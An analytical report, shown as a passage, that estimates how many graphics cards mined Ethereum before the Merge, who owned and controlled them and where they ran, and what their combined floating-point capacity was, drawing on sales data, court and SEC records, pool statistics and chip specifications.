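Peddie's original post counted only high-end and midrange desktop cards, so the 700,000 cards shipped to miners were 25% of 2.8 million. They were a much smaller share of the firm's total for the quarter, which Dow (2021), in *Graphic Add-In Board shipments Lift-off in Q1'2021*, reports as 11.8 million cards. A quarter of that total would be almost 3 million. The following quarters were similar, with 11.47 million and 12.7 million cards, according to a Jon Peddie Research release on TechPowerUp. Press coverage left out the restriction to high-end and midrange desktop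 cards. Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021) applied the 25% to graphics cards in general, and Dexter's *Cryptominers grabbed 25% of all GPUs at the start of 2021* made the error in its headline.

However, the narrower base conflicts with the reported prices. If only 2.8 million cards were midrange or better, the other 9 million were entry-level models. Yet Dow values the quarter's shipments at $12.5 billion, or $1,059 per card, which is far too much if most of the cards were cheap. Peddie's mining cards, supposedly from the better part of the range, average only $714. Peddie may have valued them closer to manufacturers' prices than to the inflated prices in shops, but does not say so in the post.

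The published attach rates don't lead to 25% either. Digital Trends' *25% of the GPUs sold in the first part of 2021* (2021) puts the usual rate at about 30% and the actual rate above 45%, based on Peddie's chart, which would make a third of the cards excess. Peddie's text describes a jump from 25% to 50%, which would make half of them excess.

The attach rate can also rise without any miners. According to Dow, shipments of desktop processors fell by 23.1% from the previous quarter. If PC sales fell by that much and card sales did not change, a rate of 30% would become 39%. People stuck at home during the pandemic were also buying new cards for PCs they already owned. Peddie acknowledges that shortages had made the model less precise than in 2017, and that the model cannot detect gamers who mined on the side.

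The growth in hashrate provides a rough check on estimates of how many cards miners bought. By Etherscan's figures, the hashrate rose from 633 TH/s on 19 May 2021 to 1,127 TH/s on 13 May 2022, an increase of 494 TH/s. If ASICs supplied 110 TH/s of this, about a tenth of the peak hashrate, graphics cards supplied the other 384 TH/s. If miners had bought 700,000 cards a quarter throughout that year, those 2.8 million cards would have had to average 137 MH/s, more than even an RTX 3090 Ti's 132 MH/s. At 3 million cards a quarter, the required average drops to 32 MH/s, low enough that some of the purchases could have replaced older cards.

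Purchases of 700,000 cards a quarter are too few to explain the boom, even though some of the growth came from gamers who began mining on cards they already had, and one quarter's purchases may not be typical of a year. Some 25% of all desktop cards is closer to what the network's growth required, although Peddie never made that claim.

### The $15 billion estimate

The most widely repeated estimate of Ethereum miners' spending comes from Bitpro Consulting, which put it at about $15 billion on graphics cards, not counting wiring and transformers. Kharif and Pan (2022) report the estimate in a Bloomberg article, *Ethereum Mining Is Going Away, and Miners Are Not Happy*, without giving a method or period. Cibean's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on graphics cards* describes Bitpro as a buyer and refurbisher of mining hardware. It adds that miners spent the money over 18 months and that the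 figure omits cards used for both gaming and mining.

Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* converted the $15 billion into a number of cards. Jon Peddie Research had counted 49.02 million desktop cards sold in 2021 for $51.8 billion, an average of $1,056. At that price, $15 billion buys 14.2 million cards. Tom's Hardware assigned the purchases to the six quarters from October 2020 to March 2022, when manufacturers shipped 73.55 million desktop cards, so miners would have bought 19% of them. The article's figure is 10%, with laptop graphics chips included in the total.

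The result depends on the average price miners paid per card. Miners had no use for the cheapest cards, which lower the market average, but large buyers may have paid less than shop prices.

| Assumed average price | Where the price comes from | Cards for $15 billion (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| $714 | Peddie's value per mining card, early 2021 | 21.0 |
| $1,056 | All desktop cards, 2021 | 14.2 |
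| $1,358 | High-end cards, early 2021 | 11.0 |

These purchases cover a limited period, so they should total less than the whole fleet, which also included older cards. At the peak, graphics cards supplied about 990 TH/s after a tenth is deducted for ASICs. If the 14.2 million newly bought cards averaged 55 MH/s, they supplied 781 TH/s of this. About 7 million older cards at 30 MH/s would have supplied the rest, for a total of 21 million cards. If the new cards averaged 45 MH/s, because some were cheaper models or had Nvidia's mining limiter, the total rises to 26 million. Both totals are within the range of 17 to 26 million estimated from the peak hashrate.

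The top row of the table, with 21 million new cards, fits the hashrate badly. At 55 MH/s each, those cards would have exceeded the entire hashrate from graphics cards. At 45 MH/s, they would have left room for only 1.5 million older cards, far fewer than the HiveOS statistics suggest. If Bitpro's $15 billion estimate is right, miners probably paid an average of about $1,000 or more per card. The estimate's agreement with the hashrate at those prices is encouraging but doesn't validate it, because Bitpro's method is unknown.

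Financial analysts produced very different figures. Two weeks later, TechCentral, a South African news site, carried a second Bloomberg article in which Pierre Ferragu of New Street Research estimated miners' purchases since the beginning of 2021 at $3 billion. At $1,056 each, that is 2.8 million cards, the same number that was too small to explain one year's growth in hashrate. Ferragu may have been counting what chip makers received rather than what miners paid, but this is unclear from the article.

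In the same article, Tristan Gerra of the investment bank Baird estimated that miners bought as much as 35% of consumer graphics cards during the run-up. That share of the six quarters of desktop shipments would be almost 26 million cards. At 40 MH/s each, they would have produced more than all the hashrate from graphics cards at the peak, so 35% looks too high as an average over the six quarters. A share near a fifth fits the ledger better than either analyst's figure.

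These conversions leave out gaming laptops, which some miners bought when desktop cards were scarce. Tom's Hardware puts laptops at about half the market for separate graphics chips, so even a small share of them could be many machines.

### Why the fleet was worth less than it cost

Luxor valued the fleet's graphics cards at $7.19 billion just after the Merge, about half of what Bitpro thought miners had spent. Spending is the total miners paid when they bought their cards, while a valuation is the number of cards in use multiplied by what they would sell for at the time.

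Prices fell sharply between those dates. Harper found that the prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 each fell by 60 or 61% between August 2021 and August 2022. A similar loss would have reduced $15 billion of purchases to $6 billion. The remaining $1.2 billion could represent older cards that miners bought before the boom. This reconciliation is approximate because miners bought at many different prices and some sold their cards before the valuation.

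The $7.19 billion valuation works out to $423 per card for a fleet of 17 million, the central estimate for the days before the Merge. That is plausible for a mix of old and new models, given that TechCentral reports an average eBay price of $793 for the RTX 3080 in late June 2022.

But Luxor may have calculated its number from the hashrate. Harper attributes it to the firm's business data without giving the calculation. Dividing it by 874 TH/s gives $8.23 per MH/s, which would price a 94 MH/s RTX 3080 at $773, very close to its price that summer. This would be expected if Luxor had multiplied the network's hashrate by a typical price per MH/s. If so, the valuation adds no evidence about how many cards there were.

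Harper also divides the $7.19 billion by an estimate of the 2021 graphics-card market, $23.9 billion, and gets 30%. Because the $7.19 billion is the resale value of a fleet that miners had built up over several years, the 30% is not their share of the world's cards. Jon Peddie Research also put desktop sales alone in 2021 at more than twice $23.9 billion.

### Purchases followed mining income

Graphics cards had gone through a similar but smaller cycle before Ethereum existed. Judge Fletcher (2023), in *E. Ohman J:or Fonder AB v. NVIDIA Corp*, recounts investors' allegations about AMD, whose cards Bitcoin miners favoured in 2013. They alleged that AMD's cards sold for up to three times their usual price as the price of Bitcoin soared. Five months after demand peaked, they said, Bitcoin had lost more than 70% of its value and miners were dumping used cards.

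Ether set off the next cycle. Its price rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to nearly $800 a year later, according to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order about Nvidia's financial reports. Nvidia's gaming revenue grew by 52% year over year in the quarter to July 2017 and by 25% in the next quarter. When cryptocurrencies weakened in 2018, cards piled up unsold. That November, Nvidia cut its sales forecast, and its shares fell by 28.5% in two trading days.

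The boom that built most of the 2022 fleet began in late 2020. Peddie notes that ether rose from $240 to a peak of $4,000 in a year. This time factories could not keep up, so extra demand raised prices far more than output. Dow reports that card shipments in the first quarter of 2021 were 24.4% higher than a year earlier, while their total value had increased by 370%. If both figures cover the same year, the average price per card nearly quadrupled.

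Card prices then followed mining income after a short delay. Harper compared them with the "hashprice", a miner's income per unit of hashrate. From May to June 2021, after China's ban on mining, Ethereum's average hashprice fell by 47%. The price of an RTX 3080 fell by 11% in June and 16% in July, a quarter in total. The price of an RTX 3070 fell by about as much, and that of an RTX 3090 by about a fifth.

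Harper cautions that nobody can separate the effect of mining from that of the chip shortage. Card prices also stopped following the hashprice in the summer of 2022, when they kept falling although the hashprice had recovered. By then, miners expected the Merge, and Harper had heard from many who were selling their cards early. Kharif and Pan report that Bitpro planned to stop buying cards because its chief executive expected them to be much cheaper after the Merge.

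Lower card prices could also make buying worthwhile when income was low. Kharif and Pan found that miners were still expanding in June 2022, when ether was down about 70% for the year, because card prices had fallen by more than half. Gerra, in contrast, thought miners' purchases had steadily declined. The ledger shows that the hashrate peaked in mid-May and was a fifth lower by September, so any cards miners were still buying no longer made up for those going offline.

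Miners who had bought late earned poor returns. One engineer in Ontario told Kharif and Pan that a year of mining had earned about $5,000 on $30,000 of hardware. The engineer's electricity cost $650 a month, or $7,800 over a year.

### Nvidia's attempt to separate miners from gamers

Nvidia had reason to find out how many of its customers were miners, because it would make too many cards if it mistook a temporary mining boom for lasting demand from gamers. It tried to divide the market by selling miners a separate product in 2017 and again in 2021.

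The mining cards had no video output, so they were useless for playing games. The fastest, the CMP 170HX, reached 164 MH/s, according to Peddie. Nvidia could report the sales of these cards exactly because it knew what they were for. The results were disappointing:

| Nvidia's fiscal quarter | Sales of mining cards |
|---|---|
| February–April 2021 | $150 million |
| May–July 2021 | $266 million (forecast: $400 million) |
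| November 2021–January 2022 | $24 million |

Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* gives the shortfall against the forecast, and TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* reports that the company expected only a "minimal contribution" from then on. The three quarters in the table total $440 million, about 3% of Bitpro's $15 billion. Miners evidently went on buying mostly gaming cards. One likely reason is that a miner who stopped could sell a gaming card to a gamer, but few people other than miners would want a card that cannot drive a monitor.

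Nvidia's other measure was the Ethash limiter on new gaming cards, which its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* says was meant to direct gaming cards to gamers and mining cards to miners. By the quarter ending in July 2021, over 80% of the latest-generation gaming cards Nvidia shipped had the limiter. It held at full strength for only about three months. By August, a workaround could restore 70% of the normal mining speed, according to TechSpot.

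A limited card was still worth buying if it could earn enough, so TechSpot's inference from the 80% that most of the cards had gone to gamers does not follow. At 70% of its normal speed, an RTX 3070 would mine at about 43 MH/s, roughly as fast as a tuned RTX 2080 Super. The limiter also raised the number of cards needed to produce a given total hashrate, because each limited card contributed less than its model name suggests.

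### What a seller can know about its buyers

Nvidia generally sells its chips to other companies, which build most of the cards and sell them to shops and PC makers. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in 2015 that Nvidia monitored these partners' sales "literally every day", according to the investors' complaint, which Fletcher quotes. Such data show how fast cards sell, but not what buyers do with them.

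According to the SEC, Nvidia could not track which gaming cards miners bought, or when, during the 2017 boom. Yet some of its sales staff, particularly in China, reported that mining was driving much of the demand, and employees who estimated the effect "using various assumptions" found that mining was a significant factor in gaming revenue growth. In its quarterly reports, Nvidia mentioned mining only in connection with its mining cards. The SEC found that this gave investors the false impression that mining had no meaningful effect on the gaming business's growth. In May 2022, Nvidia agreed to pay a $5.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

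Investors sued Nvidia over much the same period, and the two sides gave very different estimates of its mining sales. In August 2017, Huang put sales of mining cards at about $150 million for the quarter and told analysts that these cards met the large majority of miners' demand. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026) summarizes the investors' claim that almost two-thirds of mining revenue came from gaming cards. Economists working for the investors calculated that Nvidia had understated its cryptocurrency revenue by about $1.13 billion, according to *Ninth Circuit Revives "Crypto Mining" Securities Fraud Suit Against NVIDIA*, an account by Kessler Topaz, one of the investors' law firms.

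No court has decided which side was right, and none is likely to. Nvidia agreed on 25 November 2026 to settle for $290 million while denying wrongdoing, according to The News International's *Nvidia agrees to pay $290 million to settle 2018 crypto investor lawsuit* (2026). The settlement still needs a judge's approval.

In August 2021, during the second boom, Nvidia still told investors that cryptocurrency's contribution to gaming revenue was "difficult to quantify", although it was by then selling both gaming cards with the limiter and new cards for mining. Nvidia, the largest maker of the fleet's chips, could detect a surge in mining from its sales and estimate its size, but it had no list of the cards involved or their owners.

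## Who held the cards and where they ran

The ownership, location and control of a fleet of cards can each be dispersed, and one kind of dispersal does not guarantee the others. A hobbyist in Ontario could own six cards and let a pool in Hangzhou decide which blocks they worked on. A farm could keep thousands of cards in one building and divide them among several pools. The evidence for owners comes from one pool's public list of machines, the evidence for locations from labels inside the blocks, and the evidence for control from the ledger's record of winning pools.

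### How many cards shared a machine

Outsiders could rarely see the miners behind a pool. *Characterizing Ethereum's Mining Power Decentralization at a Deeper Level* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explains that miners communicated with their pools through private channels, so researchers had to look for traces of the miners on the blockchain. Nanopool was an exception because it published the speed of every worker. McDonald plotted these speeds for about 70,000 active workers a day in late 2021.

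The speeds cluster in a way that hints at the number of cards. About 21% of workers ran below 50 MH/s and 31% below 100 MH/s, roughly the limit for one card. There is another cluster near 150 MH/s, probably machines with two cards, and a much broader one around 550 MH/s, which McDonald reads as rigs with six. The hashrate was distributed very differently from the workers:

| Speed of worker | Likely hardware | Share of Nanopool's hashrate | Cards, if the whole fleet was similar |
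|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 MH/s | One card | 3% | 0.7 million |
| 100–350 MH/s | A few cards | 22% | 4 million |
| Over 350 MH/s | Six cards or more, or an ASIC | 74% | 12 million |

The last column is a new calculation that applies Nanopool's shares to the network's 874 TH/s in early September 2022 and subtracts the ASICs' tenth of the hashrate from the bottom row. It assumes 47 MH/s per card in the two lower rows and 39 MH/s for single cards. The 39 MH/s figure comes from the workers McDonald could match to a card model, which averaged 400 MH/s. If all workers had the same average, the slowest 31%, with 3% of the hashrate, averaged 39 MH/s each, a believable speed for one ordinary card. The whole network would then have had about 2.2 million mining computers.

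The boundaries between the groups are approximate. A computer with two RX 580s would still run below 100 MH/s, while one with a single tuned RTX 3090 would run above that.

Nanopool was also small, finding only 2.7% of the network's blocks in the last month of mining, based on counts in *An Event Study of the Ethereum Transition to Proof-of-Stake* (Kapengut and Mizrach, 2022). Its miners were probably mostly European, and large Asian farms may have preferred other pools. If so, big rigs had a higher share in those pools. Their share would have been lower in pools popular with gamers.

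### From machines to owners

A worker is a computer, and one person could own hundreds, as did the Nanopool miner with more than 300 Innosilicon A10s. Some worker names seem to record a machine's row and section in a farm. Some miners also gave many machines the same name, which McDonald suspects is why a few "workers" had enormous hashrates. There were therefore fewer owners than machines, and ownership was more concentrated than the table suggests.

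The only owners who had to publish their size were companies with shares on a stock exchange. They were small:

| Company | Ethereum hashrate | Share of 874 TH/s | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 6.5 TH/s, September 2022 | 0.7% | Graphics cards |
| BIT Mining | 4.8 TH/s, planned for October 2021 | 0.5% | ASICs |
| Hut 8 | 1.6 TH/s, bought in 2021 | 0.2% | Graphics cards |

Hive's figure comes from Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*. The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas* (2021) describes BIT Mining's plans and reports that the company had bought 2,000 Ethereum miners for $30 million. The planned hashrate works out to 2,400 MH/s per machine, which only an ASIC could reach. McDonald guesses that Hut 8's purchase covered 20,000 to 60,000 cards. The lower end is more likely, since 60,000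 cards would have averaged 27 MH/s each, slower than an RX 580.

Together the three companies had at most 1.5% of the network. Private farms did not have to report anything, and nobody has counted them. The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after The Merge?* (2022) describes most of the network as small-scale and individual miners, unlike Bitcoin's industrial ones, but cites no data for this.

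The Nanopool figures fit that description only if "small-scale" includes people who built rigs. The Ontario engineer who had spent $30,000 on hardware could have bought up to 28 cards at the average 2021 price, enough for four or five six-card rigs. The table's bottom row includes individuals like him as well as farms, so the data can't show how many of that row's 12 million cards were in spare rooms and how many were in warehouses. People with one card in a gaming computer supplied very little of the hashrate, at least on Nanopool.

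### Reading a location from a block

McDonald used the location of a pool's server as a clue to where its miners were, because miners usually connected to a nearby server to reduce network delay. Some pools wrote the server's name in extraData, a field in each block that holds up to 32 bytes of free text. A block labelled "ethermine-europe-west3", for instance, came through a server in western Europe. Researchers can also locate Ethereum's nodes, the computers that store and relay the ledger, but a miner working for a pool did not need to run one.

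The method has two steps:

1. Software searches the extraData field for 18 patterns, such as "eu-w" for western Europe. This assigns a region to 42% of all blocks.
2. For blocks without a label, it identifies the pool from the address that received the reward, then divides the pool's blocks among regions in fixed proportions. This covers another 48%.

The remaining 10% have no known origin.

Many of the proportions in the second step come from an experiment that Silva, Vavřička and colleagues reported in *Impact of Geo-distribution and Mining Pools on Blockchains* (2020). In April 2019 they ran four nodes, in North America, East Asia, and western and central Europe, and recorded which one received each block first. A European node was first for 94% of Nanopool's blocks, so McDonald treats Nanopool as 94% European. By the same reasoning, McDonald treats the Chinese pool SparkPool as 70% Asian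 and Ethermine as 72% European.

The experiment located each pool's gateways, the computers that released its finished blocks. Silva and colleagues note that pools placed gateways in several parts of the world to spread blocks faster and to hide their exact location from attackers. A miner in Brazil could thus count as European if the pool released its blocks through a gateway in Europe. The proportions also date from 2019, and McDonald applied them to blocks from as late as September 2022.

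Neumüller used this approach to map Ethereum mining over time. Europe, which in this map includes Russia and Ukraine, had nearly 70% of mining in early 2016. Asia overtook it and peaked at almost 60% at the end of 2019. North America stayed between about 6 and 18%. The map is not an independent check on McDonald's results, because the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology* takes its method of assigning blocks from McDonald. Cambridge could tie only some blocks to a single country, and from September 2019 it divided the mining in broader regions among countries according to where Bitcoin miners were.

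Until October 2020, Asia had more than 80% of Bitcoin mining but only 47 to 57% of Ethereum mining. Europe averaged about 35% of Ethereum mining from September 2019 to January 2022, against 13% of Bitcoin mining. Neumüller attributes the difference to Ethereum miners being able to afford more expensive electricity. Until mid-2018 their power costs seldom exceeded 40% of their income, whereas Bitcoin miners' costs at times exceeded their income in 2020. Mining with cheap, ordinary hardware at European electricity prices was therefore practical for Ethereum but often not for Bitcoin.

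McDonald also tried a source closer to the miners, the logs kept by some of the services that look up the numeric addresses of servers. A mining computer has to request the address of a pool's server before it can connect. In May 2021, McDonald checked one such log for requests for 46 servers belonging to 11 pools. China accounted for 40% of the requests, the United States for 15%, Brazil for 4%, and Indonesia and Russia for 3% each. The rest came from many other countries.

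These percentages are shares of requests, not of hashrate. A farm with a thousand machines may send few requests because its network caches the answer, and the logging service is more popular in some countries than in others. But the sample confirms that server names only roughly indicate where miners were. Servers with "asia" in their names drew extra requests from Australia as well as from Vietnam, Korea and Japan.

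Block data give some support to the figure for China. McDonald found that Chinese servers submitted about 82% of the blocks that came through labelled Asian servers. Multiplying that by Asia's 47 to 57% share of the network gives China 39 to 47% in 2019–20.

### What China's ban revealed

China's shutdown of mining in 2021 provided a test of these estimates. The hashrate was near its record of 644 TH/s on 21 May, after the State Council, China's cabinet, had called for a crackdown. It stayed at around 600 TH/s for two weeks, according to The Block's *Ethereum's hash rate sinks 20% after China's mining shutdown orders* (2021). On 9 June, Xinjiang ordered officials in one industrial zone to cut off electricity to mining farms, and Sichuan issued a similar order on 18 June. By 25 June the network's hashrate was below 500 TH/s. SparkPool alone had dropped from about 150 to 85 TH/s in little more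 than a week.

ForkLog's *Ethereum hash rate hits an all-time high* reports a hashrate of 479 TH/s at the end of June, 26% below the record. Mining income was also falling, but the timing suggests that the power cuts caused most of the drop, since the steep decline began only after the Xinjiang order.

A drop of 26% is well below China's share, which was about 40% according to the other evidence. New cards elsewhere may have hidden part of the loss, and some Chinese miners, especially those with a few rigs at home, may never have stopped. Bitcoin's hashrate fell much further, by 60% from its highest to its lowest point in the figures ForkLog quotes and by 38% in June according to Cambridge Judge Business School.

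Ethereum's hashrate also recovered faster than Bitcoin's. The Block's *Ethereum's hash rate rebounds to new highs during NFT summer* (2021) reports that the seven-day average passed 600 TH/s for the first time in late August, and on 12 September the network set a new record. When ForkLog reported Ethereum's recovery, Bitcoin's hashrate was still 30% below its May peak.

It is much less clear where the Chinese cards went. The best-documented moves were of Bitcoin machines, such as the 3,819 that BIT Mining installed in Kazakhstan. BitRiver, a Russian company that houses other people's mining equipment, signed contracts with Chinese clients for 150 MW but did not say which coins they mined. From April to August 2021, the US share of Bitcoin mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4%, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1% and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%. No comparable figures exist for Ethereum. On Neumüller's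 map, Asia's share falls after the ban, but the share of blocks with no known origin rises, so some miners may have stayed where they were and switched to pools that did not label their blocks.

Miners could also sell graphics cards to gamers, which they could not do with Bitcoin machines. Chinese miners sold used cards in large numbers, and prices for various models on the Chinese market fell by 20 to 50% within a month. Other miners bought some of these cards, so a card could return to the network under a new owner, perhaps in another country.

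Many cards probably never left China. By late September SparkPool was back to 142 TH/s, close to its level before the shutdown orders, and CoinDesk's *Chinese Ethereum Mining Pool SparkPool to Halt All Services Due to Crackdown* (2021) reports that Chinese miners had quietly resumed. Some of SparkPool's customers were abroad, so its recovery does not measure mining in China. New miners also contributed to the network's recovery. An analyst quoted by CoinDesk said mining had stayed more profitable than expected after a change to Ethereum's fees in August, and that this was attracting people.

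### Who could direct the hashrate

Control of mining was far more concentrated than ownership of the cards. The table shows the largest pools and their shares of blocks in Ethereum's last month of mining, from 14 August to 14 September 2022, calculated from Kapengut and Mizrach's block counts.

| Pool | Blocks | Share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ethermine | 56,960 | 28.6% |
| F2Pool | 29,304 | 14.7% |
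| Hiveon | 20,436 | 10.3% |
| 2Miners | 14,452 | 7.3% |
| Poolin (two addresses) | 10,807 | 5.4% |
| Flexpool | 9,859 | 5.0% |
| Nanopool | 5,419 | 2.7% |

The top three pools found more than half of the blocks. The Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, sums the squares of the market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Kapengut and Mizrach calculate 1,245 for the ten largest addresses, and *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) gives almost the same value, 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight pools of equal size would score about the same.

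*Autopsy of Ethereum's Post-Merge Reward System* (2023) attributes the 20.9% of blocks outside the ten largest entities to small-scale and solo miners. This figure is better treated as an upper limit on those miners' share, since smaller pools found many of the blocks.

A pool operator decided what went into each block. The pool assembled the transactions and sent its miners a summary to work on, and the miners sent back their best guesses. This gave the operator several powers:

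- It could leave out transactions. After the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of payments, in August 2022, Ethermine stopped processing deposits and withdrawals for it, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022).
- It could delay transactions whenever it found several blocks in a row. Ethermine once found 14, about three minutes' worth.
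- It could submit empty blocks, which were quicker to prepare. Silva and colleagues found no transactions in 1.45% of blocks in April 2019, but in more than a quarter of those from one pool, Zhizhu.
- It could mine two versions of the same block and collect an uncle reward for the spare. The same study counted 1,750 such pairs in a month.

None of these powers let a pool operator make the cards compute something else. The pool supplied the puzzle, but the program solving it ran on the miner's own computer. Hiveon came closest to that kind of control because it also made HiveOS, the operating system on many rigs.

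Miners could also leave a pool by entering another pool's server address in their software, and this worked on a large scale when SparkPool closed. In late September 2021, after China declared all cryptocurrency business illegal, SparkPool announced that it would shut down within days. It had about 22% of the network, just behind Ethermine's 24%, according to PYMNTS's *China's Crypto Ban Shutters Ethereum Miner Sparkpool*. Compass Mining, which sells mining services, reported that the network lost little hashrate because miners moved to other pools. By 2 November the network had reached a record 747 TH/s, according to The Block's *Ethereum hash rate sets all-time high as price surges* (2021).

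Meanwhile, F2Pool's share jumped from about 8% to nearly 25%. McDonald suggests large farms leaving China may have caused the jump. A simpler explanation is that many of SparkPool's miners moved to F2Pool, which also had servers in China.

Miners moved readily when a pool closed, but there is little sign that they left pools over an operator's conduct. *Decentralization in Bitcoin and Ethereum Networks* (2018) argues that miners could hardly detect censorship by their pool, and points out that on three occasions Bitcoin pools passed 51% of the network and miners did not break them up. Ethermine's experience fits this argument, since its 28.6% share in the weeks just after it dropped Tornado Cash was higher than its share a year earlier. With the Merge so close, though, even miners who objected had little reason to switch.

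### How far "consumer" describes the fleet

The graphics cards that mined Ethereum were mostly consumer models. The main exceptions were Nvidia's mining-only models and professional cards. McDonald estimates that the mining-only models supplied about 28 TH/s, or 3% of the network in September 2022, based on Nvidia's reported sales of $526 million and the price Hut 8 paid per unit of hashrate. Hive had about 38,000 Nvidia cards, including workstation and data-centre models such as the A4000 and A40, but that is only 0.2% of a fleet of 17 million. Even with other companies' professional cards added, more than nine in ten cards were probably models sold for playing games.

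The word "consumer" describes the cards much better than it describes how people used them. A typical card ran in a purpose-built rig with several other cards and few other parts. By the Nanopool figures, only about 700,000 cards, or 4% of the fleet, mined alone in a computer. Even if lone cards were three times as common on other pools, they would come to about 2 million, an eighth of the total. The hashrate is therefore mostly a count of gaming cards that people had gathered to mine with, and it gives very little indication of how many more were in the world's gaming computers.

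## From cards to floating-point capacity

Graphics cards produced about 787 of the network's 874 TH/s in early September 2022, and ASICs produced the remaining tenth. Comparing those cards with supercomputers or AI data centres requires a figure in FLOP/s. Published studies measure the fleet only in cards, dollars or watts, so the FLOP/s figures below are new calculations. They give nominal capacity, which is the sum of the manufacturers' peak ratings. AI work could have used only part of it.

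### Why a guess has no fixed price in FLOP/s

An Ethash guess involves no floating-point arithmetic at all. Blending 64 reads into the mix takes about 2,000 multiplications of whole numbers, and the scrambling at the start and end uses simple operations on bits. The only possible exchange rate is therefore a hypothetical one, the number of floating-point operations a card could have done in the time it took to make one guess:

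FLOP per guess = peak FLOP/s ÷ hashrate

This number varies from card to card. The GTX 1660 Super and the GTX 1070 Ti both mined at about 33 MH/s, but Nvidia's specifications work out to 5.0 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) for the 1660 Super and 8.2 for the 1070 Ti. The 1660 Super could therefore have done 152,000 operations per guess, and the 1070 Ti 248,000. The 1660 Super mined as fast with a slower processor because it had faster memory.

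### Precision and matrix units

A FLOP/s figure means little without its precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, but neural networks work with 16 or fewer because a small rounding error in one of billions of numbers rarely changes the result. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and can be processed faster.

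It also matters whether a chip has matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network goes into multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies one pair of numbers at a time and adds the product to a running total. A matrix unit does this for a block of numbers at once. Nvidia has built matrix units into its RTX gaming cards since 2018, but AMD had none in its gaming cards until after the Merge.

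The table gives peak ratings for three cards that miners used and for two Nvidia data-centre chips, the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022).

| Chip | 32-bit, ordinary units (TFLOP/s) | 16-bit, fastest units (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit, fastest units (trillion operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 580 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| RTX 3070 | 20.3 | 40.6 | 163 |
| RTX 3080 | 29.8 | 59.5 | 238 |
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 |
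| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 |

An RTX 3080 is about 50% faster than an A100 in 32-bit arithmetic but has less than a fifth of the A100's speed at 16 bits. The RX 580 gains no speed from lower precision, because it has no matrix units and its ordinary units process 16-bit numbers no faster than 32-bit ones.

The table uses "dense" ratings. Nvidia often advertises figures twice as high, which apply only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros the chip can skip. The 16-bit column gives speeds with running totals kept in 32 bits, as AI training usually requires. Nvidia's gaming cards run twice as fast with 16-bit totals, which brings the RTX 3080 to 119 TFLOP/s, but the A100 and H100 run no faster.

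### Working the conversion through three cards

For the RTX 3070, the calculation has three steps:

1. The card has 5,888 arithmetic units. Each can do a multiplication and an addition per clock cycle, and the rated clock is 1.725 GHz. Multiplying 5,888 by 2 and by 1.725 billion gives 20.3 TFLOP/s.
2. Dividing that by the card's tuned mining speed of 61.3 MH/s gives 331,000 FLOP per guess.
3. Multiplying by 787 trillion guesses per second gives 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s for a fleet made up entirely of RTX 3070s.

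The other two cards go through the same steps:

| If every card were a | Mining speed (MH/s) | FLOP per guess, 32-bit | Fleet at 32-bit (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 580 | 29 | 213,000 | 1.7 × 10^20 |
| RTX 3080 | 93.9 | 317,000 | 2.5 × 10^20 |
| RTX 3070 | 61.3 | 331,000 | 2.6 × 10^20 |

Attributing all 874 TH/s to graphics cards would raise the range to between 1.9 and 2.9 × 10^20.

This calculation does not use the number of cards. If the average card was slower than assumed, there were more cards, and the two errors largely cancel. The fleet's 32-bit capacity is therefore less uncertain than its card count.

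Other cards would give different totals. A fleet of GTX 1660 Supers would come to only 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, while a fleet of Radeon RX 6900 XTs, each rated at 23 TFLOP/s and mining at 64.5 MH/s, would come to 2.8 × 10^20. Cards still restricted by Nvidia's mining limiter would also raise the total. An RTX 3070 limited to 43 MH/s, for example, could have done 472,000 floating-point operations per guess.

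In the simplest reasonable model of the mixed fleet, half the hashrate comes from RTX 3070s and half from RX 580s, which stand in for all the older cards. The even split is a guess, but some evidence supports it. In the HiveOS statistics of November 2021, the RTX 3070 alone made up 9% of cards and so about 13% of the hashrate. If Bitpro's spending estimate is right, cards bought since October 2020 supplied 65 to 79% of the graphics cards' hashrate at the peak, but some of those were AMD cards or cheap Nvidia models without matrix units. A third and two-thirds are sensible limits for the newer cards' share.

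If each of the two cards supplied half the hashrate, the fleet had 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 32 bits. A split of one-third to two-thirds gives 2.0 or 2.3 × 10^20, depending on which card has the larger share, so about 2 × 10^20 is a fair summary. Capacity at the May 2022 peak would have been about a quarter higher.

These ratings also assume full clock speeds. At Tom's Hardware's mining setting of 960 MHz, an RTX 3070 could do about 11 TFLOP/s, little more than half its rating. Owners could restore the full speed in software, but the card would then use more power and produce more heat.

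### What changes at lower precision

The mixture matters much more at 16 bits, because the newer Nvidia cards double their speed and the RX 580 does not.

| Precision | All RX 580s | All RTX 3070s | Half the hashrate from each | RTX 3070 share of a third to two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.7 × 10^20 | 2.6 × 10^20 | 2.1 × 10^20 | 2.0–2.3 × 10^20 |
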